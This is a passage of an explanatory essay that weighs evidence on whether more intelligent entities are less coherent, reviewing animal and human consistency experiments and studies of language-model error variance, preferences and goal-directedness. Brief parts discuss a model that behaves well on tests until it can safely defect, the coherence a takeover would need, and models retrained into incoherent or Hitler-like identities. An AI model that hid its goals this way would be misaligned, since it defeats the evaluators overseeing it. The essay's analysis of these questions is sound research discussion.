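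All of this bears on the probability that raters would have produced the downward slopes even if more intelligent entities were no less coherent than others. Suppose that probability is 0.6, because stereotypes, shared clues and fame could each have produced the slopes. Suppose also that the slopes would have appeared with probability 0.9 if more intelligent entities really are less coherent. This second probability is below 1 because vague questions and noisy rankings could have hidden the relationship. Both figures are guesses for illustration.

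Suppose the claim is true in 50 of 100 cases. Downward slopes appear in 45 of those 50 cases and in 30 of the other 50. The claim is therefore true in 45 of the 75 cases with downward slopes, or 60%. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance before seeing the slopes should now give it 60%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5.

On the same guesses, the survey would have changed the estimate more if the raters hadn't produced the slopes. The claim would have been true in 5 of the remaining 25 cases, so the estimate would have dropped from 50% to 20%. The survey was a reasonable way to look for evidence against the hot mess hypothesis, but finding the slopes does little to confirm it, because too many other things would produce the same result.

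Raising the probability of seeing the slopes if the claim is true from 0.9 to 1 would move the final estimate only from 60% to 62.5%. Halving the probability of seeing them if the claim is false, from 0.6 to 0.3, would move it to 75%. A better study should therefore focus on making the slopes unlikely if the claim is false.

Repeating the survey with eleven similar scientists wouldn't do that. If a stereotype produced the original slopes, the new raters would probably hold it too and produce the same slopes whether or not the claim was true. The second survey would then leave the estimate at about 60%. If the two surveys were independent, we could multiply the ratios, getting 2.25 and an estimate of 69%.

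A third group of raters would be more useful if they ranked the same entities by how simple their behaviour is. Researchers could then compare entities of equal simplicity. In the invented example in which raters gave half the weight to simplicity, the correlation of −0.57 disappears after this adjustment. If a slope remained, it would need another explanation, and a real fall in coherence would be a stronger candidate. However, noisy simplicity rankings would remove only part of the false slope, and if simplicity really does help things to be coherent, the adjustment would remove part of a true one.

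Hiding the entities' names would weaken the stereotypes. Raters could read a record of an unnamed organisation's decisions and judge whether later decisions undid earlier ones. Researchers could give the intelligence raters records from one year and the coherence raters records from another, so that the two groups don't rely on the same clue. They could also choose the organisations at random and define coherence by specific acts, such as cancelling a project within a year of starting it.

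Such a study would be a harder test of the hypothesis. Suppose it had a 70% chance of finding the slopes if the hypothesis were true and a 20% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio would then be 3.5, and finding the slopes would raise the estimated probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 78%.

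## Ratings compared with measured consistency in animals and people

Biologists and economists test consistency by offering an animal or a person a series of choices and checking whether the choices fit together. If raters can recognise coherence, the creatures they rank as more coherent should do better on these tests. Nobody appears to have collected both rankings and test results for the same entities, so we have to compare the 2023 survey with experiments that other researchers ran for other reasons.

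### Circular choices and irrelevant options

The simplest test of consistency is transitivity. An animal or a person fails it if their choices form a circle, like those of the pizza lover who paid a penny and ended up with the slice they started with.

Another test adds an option that should make no difference. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* gives the example of a couple choosing between two wines at a restaurant, one at £5 and one at £25. They order the £5 wine. A week later the list also has a £1,000 bottle, and they order the £25 wine. If they gave each wine a fixed value, a bottle they were never going to order wouldn't change their choice between the other two. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and researchers call the extra option a decoy.

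Both tests fit the survey's phrase "a single fixed utility function" quite well, but they are less relevant to "self-undermining behavior", since a couple who order a better wine than they did last week haven't necessarily harmed themselves.

### Slime moulds

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain. It feeds by flowing towards food and engulfing it. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman of the University of Sydney offered it oatmeal at three concentrations, in light or in darkness. Bright light damages slime moulds, so a rich but brightly lit meal involves a trade-off. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, the researchers fed some of the moulds and starved others, offered two options at a time, and later added a third.

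The moulds went to a 5% oatmeal mixture in the light about as often as to a 3% mixture in the dark. When Latty and Beekman added a 1% mixture in the dark, the moulds mostly ignored it, but about 80% of them now went to the 3% mixture and only about 20% to the 5% one. The decoy was just as dark as the 3% mixture and had less food, so the 3% mixture gained from the comparison, much as the £25 wine did.

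This should surprise anyone who expects a slime mould to be consistent because it simply moves towards food. But a creature can evidently fail a test of consistency and still make sensible trade-offs. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes experiments in which slime moulds went into the light for food that was at least five times as concentrated, and in which they spread themselves over several of 11 foods to get close to their ideal balance of protein and carbohydrate.

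The experiment counts against the idea that being simple is enough to give a creature stable preferences. According to National Geographic, hummingbirds, starlings, honeybees and people also value options by comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that slime moulds are less coherent than people.

### Ants and their colonies

The survey's raters ranked an ant as more coherent than AlphaGo. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave isolated *Temnothorax* ants and whole colonies a choice between two nest sites. Isolated ants switched their preference between the two sites after experiencing an unattractive decoy, but colonies did not.

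Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports that 26 colonies split roughly evenly between the two nests and that decoys had no effect. A decoy that resembled nest B but was even brighter inside, for example, might have been expected to make nest B more popular. In a colony, many ants may know about only one nest, and the choice emerges as they recruit one another. Few of them have to make the comparison that misleads an isolated ant.

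Sharing out a decision doesn't always make choices more consistent. A slime mould also shares out its decisions, since each part of the cell contracts in response to its own surroundings, but the decoy still sways its choice. *Temnothorax* colonies and slime moulds both rely on positive feedback, in which an option that is gaining support attracts more of it. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* explains the difference between them by how strong this feedback is.

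If a colony is more intelligent than one of its ants, the more intelligent entity was more consistent here, contrary to the hot mess hypothesis. That premise is debatable, though, because *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites an experiment in which colonies beat individual ants at a difficult perceptual task but lost to them at an easy one. It is also unclear whether the survey's raters pictured a colony or a single insect when they read "ant". Their high ranking of ants is easier to justify if they pictured a colony.

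Ant colonies change their preferences with experience. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which colonies chose between a nest with a small entrance and a darker nest with a larger one. Of 26 colonies, 10 picked the small entrance at first, but 17 did after a round in which the nests differed only in entrance size. Among another 28 colonies, the number picking the dark nest rose from 16 to 19 after a round in which only the light differed, an increase that could easily be chance. A colony that learns which features to look for is hardly incoherent, but a rater who took the word "fixed" seriously would have to give it a lower rating.

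### The price test

Economists usually measure consistency with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, the shopping-basket test in Afriat's theorem. Suppose a woman spends $8 on fruit each day and always prefers more fruit to less.

| Day | Price of an orange | Price of an apple | What she buys for $8 | Cost that day of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | 3 oranges, 2 apples | $7 |
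| Tuesday | $1 | $2 | 2 oranges, 3 apples | $7 |

On each day she could have bought the other day's basket and had a dollar left, for another apple on Monday or another orange on Tuesday. Her choice on Monday therefore implies that she prefers Monday's basket, but her choice on Tuesday implies the opposite, so no single utility function is consistent with both choices.

Most people occasionally make choices that contradict each other, so economists also measure how serious the contradictions are. They shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. In this example, the budgets have to shrink from $8 to $7, so the woman scores 7/8, or 0.875, where 1 is perfect consistency.

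### A worm that passes one test and fails another

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) gave it the price test in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. They held each worm where two streams of bacteria met, one more nutritious than the other, and counted how often it swallowed from each. A more dilute stream counts as having a higher price, because the worm has to swallow more often to get the same amount of food. Across seven combinations of prices, the worms' average choices contained no contradictions.

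The worms' consistency is weaker evidence of maximising than it seems. Each worm faced only one combination of prices, so the test used choices averaged over many worms. Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms eating at random would pass it 87% of the time. If a perfect maximiser always passes, the result favours maximising over random eating by a likelihood ratio of only 1 to 0.87, or about 1.15. They therefore fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict how worms would do with 11 budgets, a test that random eaters pass only 6% of the time. They estimated that the worms would have at least a 98% chance of passing, but no worm has taken this harder test.

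Other experiments found contradictions in the same species. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish with two options on opposite sides and counted where they went. Using various doses of seven attractive chemicals, they compared 378 pairs of options, which form 3,276 sets of three. The worms' choices were mostly transitive. Iwanir and colleagues estimate that about 10% to 15% of cases overall were intransitive, but warn that the figure depends greatly on the chemicals. Complete circles were rarer, at 3% of the 243 sets that involved three different options and gave clear results.

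A crowd's choices can form a circle even when every individual's choices are transitive. Suppose a third of the worms rank three smells A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the worms will choose A over B, two thirds B over C, and two thirds C over A. Iwanir and colleagues ruled out this explanation for their clearest circle. They retested the few worms that had gone against the majority in one of the circle's pairs, and these worms now mostly made the majority's choice. The circle came from the worms' sense of smell. A moderate background of one chemical made a second, normally attractive chemical repel them, but a background of the second did not make the first repel them.

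So to rate how coherent a worm is, a person would have to decide whether eating two kinds of bacteria or smelling three chemicals is more typical of its life.

### Education and cognitive ability in people

The largest of these experiments on people somewhat supports the view that coherence rises with ability. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave the price test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person decided 25 times how to divide points between two accounts at varying exchange rates, knowing that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out. People with more education or higher incomes were more consistent on average, and so were younger people, though scores varied widely within each group.

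Choi and colleagues also estimated that, among households with the same income, education and occupations, a household had 15% to 19% more wealth if the person who managed its money scored one standard deviation higher on consistency. They took this as a sign that the test measures an ability people use outside the laboratory.

*Measures of cognitive ability and choice inconsistency* (2024) found that scores on two reasoning tests predicted how inconsistently people chose when money was at stake. The tests were Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles, and the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. This held for children's choices about risk and about waiting for a reward, and for adults' choices about risk.

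Caliari (2026), in *On the relation between rationality and consistency*, argues that correlations of this kind may come from features of the tests unrelated to consistency. In an experiment designed to isolate consistency, Caliari found that less sophisticated decision-makers often relied on simple rules and so chose consistently, while more sophisticated ones deliberately randomised and so appeared inconsistent. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that simple rules can work on the price test too. Someone who always puts the same number of points in each account will get a perfect score without thinking about the exchange rates.

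Caliari's result resembles the hot mess hypothesis, but the inconsistency is harmless. A diner who likes two dishes equally and tosses a coin each week to choose between them loses nothing, and people wouldn't say she is sabotaging herself.

Consistency in one setting may not carry over to another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compared 1,055 consumers' supermarket purchases with their choices in a task much like the Dutch one, and found no correlation between the two consistency scores. This suggests that consistency is more than one trait, but the shopping scores may be misleading because preferences change over time. A couple who have a baby in June will buy different things in July, and the test may count the change as a contradiction.

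### Why a test and a rating can disagree

A laboratory session covers very little of a life, whereas the survey's raters were thinking about years of behaviour. They could fairly give a low rank to the founder who builds a company in March and dismantles it in June, even though she could score a perfect 1 on the price test in both months. They could also fairly rank a slime mould high because it seeks food and avoids light all its life, even if a decoy sways its choices in a test.

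Inconsistent choices can also serve a goal. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal getting food at the fastest possible rate can still violate transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the foods on offer are clues to what will be available soon. For example, a bird might sensibly pass up a meal that takes a long time to eat if another food nearby suggests that something better will turn up.

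The biggest obstacle to checking the survey is the lack of a common scale. An 80/20 split among slime moulds, circular choices in 3% of a worm's sets of smells and a score of 0.875 on a price test measure different things. The results also depend on how hard the researchers make the choice. Latty and Beekman's decoy affected the moulds' choice between two foods they liked equally, and it would probably have had much less effect if one food had been far better. Nobody could use these figures to tell whether an ant is more coherent than a sloth, or by how much.

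### A measure for organisations

Tests of choice are harder to apply to organisations. Economists can check whether a company would have earned more at this year's prices by repeating last year's mix of inputs and outputs. But this test assumes that the company's goal is profit, and there is no equivalent test for Congress.

Sohl-Dickstein proposes estimating how much of a scarce resource an organism or organisation uses for things other than survival, reproduction or a mission. A higher share would mean less coherence. This would at least put organisms and organisations on the same scale, but nobody appears to have done it.

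Measured incoherence depends on what counts as serving the mission. Suppose a charity spends £600,000 on drilling wells, £250,000 on fundraising and £150,000 on a lawsuit between two of its directors. Its incoherence is 15% if fundraising counts as part of the mission and 40% if it doesn't. Sohl-Dickstein lists fundraising among the unclear cases, along with animals' play and sexual displays. He hopes the overall pattern will hold however such cases are classified, and recommends testing whether it does.

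A more serious problem is that the measure may favour the hot mess hypothesis from the start. An oak can do little with its sunlight except grow and make acorns, while a person who has earned enough by noon can spend the afternoon playing chess. Creatures intelligent enough to have spare time would therefore score as less coherent, however single-mindedly they played. Most people would call a charity a hot mess if its two departments constantly undid each other's work, but it could score as perfectly coherent if both spent their whole budgets on its mission.

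## Ratings compared with measured goal pursuit in AI systems

AI models are much easier to test than charities. A researcher can ask the same model the same question 30 times, and the model will have no memory of its other attempts. Researchers have used this to measure whether a model's errors repeat, whether its preferences fit together, and whether it applies its abilities to the goal it is given. All three sound like coherence, so any of them might seem to be a way to check the 2023 survey, in which the AI models that one group ranked as more intelligent were generally the ones that another group ranked as less coherent.

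### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues took their method from statistics. When a model answers one question many times, its error has two parts. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. With suitable definitions, error equals bias squared plus variance, and error-incoherence is variance divided by error.

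In their coding test, a model tries to repair real software, and automatic checks pass or fail the repair. Suppose one check passes in 24 of 30 attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8 and the target is 1. Bias squared is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Their sum is 0.20, the failure rate. Error-incoherence is variance divided by that sum, or 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. Now suppose the check passes in only 6 of the 30 attempts. Variance is still 0.16, but bias squared is 0.64, so error-incoherence drops to 0.2. The outcomes vary equally in both cases, but the scores differ because one model usually succeeds and the other usually fails.

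Besides the coding test, Hägele and colleagues used two multiple-choice exams, MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and a set of questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3. On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable.

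### Longer reasoning and larger models

These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on every kind of task. A LessWrong commenter called this trivial, arguing that harder questions cause more slips but that there is no reason for consistent misbehaviour to increase too.

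For each question, the researchers compared attempts with longer-than-usual reasoning against shorter ones. Accuracy was similar, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, so the difficulty of the question can't be the whole explanation. A model that is unsure of an answer may both reason for longer and answer less consistently, so this doesn't show that long reasoning makes errors erratic. Uncertainty also fits better with the finding that telling the models to reason for longer slightly lowered error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4.

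Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but in Meta's Llama 3 family, error-incoherence on the hardest questions did not rise with size.

The clearest rise in variance's share of error came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the smallest models missed the lowest point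 because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were aiming somewhere else.

### How a better model gets a worse score

Error-incoherence is the proportion of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both squared bias and variance fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, for a total error of 0.40 and an error-incoherence of 0.25. A larger model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03, for a total error of 0.04 and an error-incoherence of 0.75. The larger model makes a tenth of the error and varies less from one attempt to the next, but its error-incoherence is three times as high.

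The same LessWrong critique gives the extreme example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of the model's error is variance, and the critic asks why that should reassure anyone about its goals. But a broken program that gives the same answer to every question scores as extremely coherent.

Sohl-Dickstein agreed about the broken program. He answered the larger complaint by separating how often a model fails from what its failures look like, and said his team was asking only about the second. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, because someone who wants to know whether a very reliable system's next accident will look planned or look like a lapse needs a proportion.

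It works less well against the critic's objection that the paper ignores models that would behave well until they could safely stop. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which counts as bias. That is true once the model acts, but while it is still trying to pass its tests, researchers would record only its unintended mistakes, which could be as erratic as any other model's.

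Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves unpredictably, so a measure that treats variation as noise could rate excellent play as incoherent.

When Hägele and colleagues renamed their measure, they also revised their blog post to describe an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper. One author also named two kinds of coherence the team had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within a single attempt resemble one another. The second seems more relevant to a takeover, which would require many related actions in one long run.

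### The same answers, measured differently

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the exam answers behind the results on model size. They first ran the original team's code on invented answers to a three-option question, and found that a model that was nearly always right scored as more incoherent than one that was guessing. The model that was right eight times out of nine got an error-incoherence of 1, the maximum, while the one that spread its answers evenly over the three options got 0.94. A model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine got 0.125.

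This happens because the exam version of the formula uses logarithms instead of squares, which makes the "average" answer nearly the same as the most common one. If the most common answer is correct, bias is close to zero and every mistake counts as variance.

Error-incoherence for a whole exam is then roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The small one is always wrong on five questions and right seven times out of ten on the others, so it gives 15 unusual answers and 65 wrong ones, a ratio of 0.23. The large one is always wrong on one question and right nine times out of ten on the others, so it gives 9 unusual answers and 19 wrong ones, a ratio of 0.47. The large model changes its answer less often but scores about twice as high, mainly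 because it is consistently wrong on fewer questions.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the real answers, including how often two attempts disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, the largest model in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families had lower values on all four measures than the smallest. The result was the same on GPQA.

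Hägele and colleagues wanted to know the makeup of the errors, so the original calculation isn't wrong. But a person who calls someone a hot mess is usually also thinking about how often things go wrong. In that everyday sense, the larger models were more coherent.

### Choices between two outcomes

A model can answer exam questions consistently without having consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested preferences by making 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented the options in both orders and combined repeated answers.

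The researchers then looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each model's choices, allowing for some randomness, and used it to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average of their outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

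This is the closest measurement to the survey's phrase "a single fixed utility function", and the trend is the opposite of what the hot mess hypothesis predicts. However, Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. A forced choice can't reveal the preference gaps EJT described, because a model with no preference must still pick an answer. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment that added a neutral option to similar choices, and GPT-4o picked it every time.

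Combining repeated answers can also create an order that no single set of answers has. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes by choosing within each pair, and does so three times:

| | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | A | B | C |
| Second time | A | C | A |
| Third time | B | B | A |
| Majority | A | B | A |

The majority choices give the ranking A, B, C, but none of the model's three sets of choices does. The first set is circular, and the other two give different rankings. Wasson and Song (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something similar in real data. When they combined a model's answers to moral dilemmas, the result was transitive but matched none of the individual sets of choices.

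### Improving one of the options

If a model would rather a village got a clinic than a park, it should also prefer a better-equipped clinic to the same park. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 outcomes, most or all adapted from the list Mazeika and colleagues used. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

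The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so confusion about which versions were better can't explain the failures.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
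| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Pass rates did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and a Mistral model with 3 billion parameters scored 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make small models more coherent. Reasoning greatly raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's.

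A model fails the test if it chooses a worse version 11 times out of 20 and a better one only 10 times. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, and its average choices hardly changed between the worst versions and the best. Reasoning also reduced the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4 models clearly responded to the improvements, from 82.3% to 70.0% for Mini. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from models that stick to one answer however good the alternative becomes. Sticking to one answer can be sensible, as when the alternative is someone's life, but it can also be a sign of rigidity.

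A single score for each model also hides large differences between subjects, as does asking raters to give each model one position in a list. With reasoning, the models passed 89% of comparisons about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom.

### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

The survey's coherence question was about behaviour, and stating a preference is a very small part of what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred.

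The researchers first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. These utilities predicted held-back choices with 94.4% accuracy. The researchers then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome among its favourites and once for an outcome among its least favourite. A panel of AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

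The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better entries when prompted differently. Entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the models to make an effort, and 61.2% of the time when it called them "world-class" instead of "skilled." Some consequences also affected their writing, since entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

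A model can therefore have preferences that fit a utility function very well and make no detectable effort to satisfy them. The same preferences might still matter if the model were choosing between actions, or if it believed in the sponsor. In these writing tasks, though, the fitted utilities did not help predict how well the models wrote.

### Contradictions in newer models

Most of the models that Hägele and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Graham and colleagues tested 16 models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, with a method designed to exclude harmless variation. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that a sensible agent is unlikely to be indifferent about, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times. Another model then grouped the answers, putting two in different groups if no single agent could sincerely hold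 both.

A model that always took the same position would average 1 position per question. The 16 models averaged about 1.06, and each took a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues warn that these results don't prove the models are coherent, because they designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions. The test is also poor at ranking capable models against one another, because their scores are so close to the ideal.

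The test did detect models that researchers had deliberately retrained on a narrow set of examples. When asked 20 times to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, but a version retrained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another version, which had learned harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often claimed to be Hitler when asked "Who are you?" It was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?"

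The Hitler version of GPT-4.1 solved 95% of a set of school maths problems, and the original solved 94%. Developers can evidently make a model much less coherent without making it worse at maths. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary examples into the training data of two other retrained models, the models' consistency returned to the original level. In these cases coherence depended on the training data, and a ranking by capability would not have shown the difference.

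### Using the abilities a model has

Everitt and colleagues applied their measure of goal-directedness to eight models, using tasks with toy blocks. The score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 14 cm on average, the model's measuring skill should let it reach 18 cm, and it actually reaches 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 14) / (18 − 14), or 0.75.

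To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested each skill separately. Each measurement of a block's height was slightly wrong, but models could repeat it any number of times. The models took many measurements when estimating one block's height was the whole task, but all eight took significantly fewer when it was the first step in building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued with the poor estimates.

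Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest on goal-directedness, but most models fell short of the full score on at least some tasks. The models ranked in much the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. The score did not simply measure capability. GPT-4o built a tower to instructions almost perfectly but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower, which lowered its goal-directedness score. Encouragement such as "really go for it" helped only a little.

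A model can score low without having conflicting goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be consistently serving that goal. They had to leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their actions. They ran the tests in early 2025, and the much more capable agents now in use could score very differently.

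*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined how one model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grid mazes. Its moves became less accurate as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

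A detour to a useless key looks to an onlooker like a second goal, or perhaps a habit. The researchers also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the maze with approximate positions for the model and its target. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map, so some moves that look aimless may be reasonable attempts to reach the goal by an agent that is slightly wrong about where things are. The survey's raters, like anyone else who saw only the behaviour, could not tell such attempts from aimless moves.

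### Whether any of this checks the survey

Here is how the main measurements line up with the survey's wording.

| Measurement | What has to be consistent | Trend with size or capability | Closest survey phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence (Hägele and colleagues) | The errors a model makes on one question | Mixed | None |
| Changes of answer (Graham and colleagues) | All answers to one question | More consistent | "Hot mess", loosely |
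| Preference circles (Mazeika and colleagues) | Choices between outcomes | More consistent | "Single fixed utility function" |
| Improved options (Ajayi and colleagues) | Choices as one option gets better | No clear trend | "Self-consistent set of goals" |
| Use of ability (Everitt and colleagues) | Effort on an assigned task | No strong link | None |

None of these measures self-undermining directly, although the survey asked about it by name.

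The measurements don't confirm the survey's ranking of AI models. On the measures closest to the survey's wording, larger models are more consistent or show no clear trend. This is some evidence against extending the survey's downward slope to today's language models. It doesn't refute the ranking itself, because the raters judged different systems, and some of these, such as image classifiers, can't be asked about their preferences.

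People who cite these studies can easily overlook such differences. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) states that "Coherence improves with scale and with explicit training", and cites Mazeika and colleagues for the effect of scale. It mentions that Ajayi and colleagues found substantial incoherence and a benefit from reasoning, but not that they found no rise in coherence with scale.

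Even if error-incoherence had risen with model size in every experiment, that would not have validated the survey. Suppose that, across the same set of models, the raters' coherence ranking and a measured kind of consistency each correlate with intelligence at −0.6. The correlation between the ranking and the measurement could still be anywhere from −0.28 to 1, so the models that raters considered most coherent could even tend to be the less consistent ones.

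For example, diners might rank expensive restaurants as less friendly, and an inspector might find that these restaurants vary their menus more. Friendliness and menu variety would then both be related to price, but menu variety still wouldn't be a good way to measure how friendly the waiters are.

To validate the ranking, researchers would have to compare ratings with measurements of the same quantity, model by model, which nobody appears to have done. They could ask people to rank the 16 models that Graham and colleagues tested by how often each contradicts itself, then compare that ranking with how often each model actually does.
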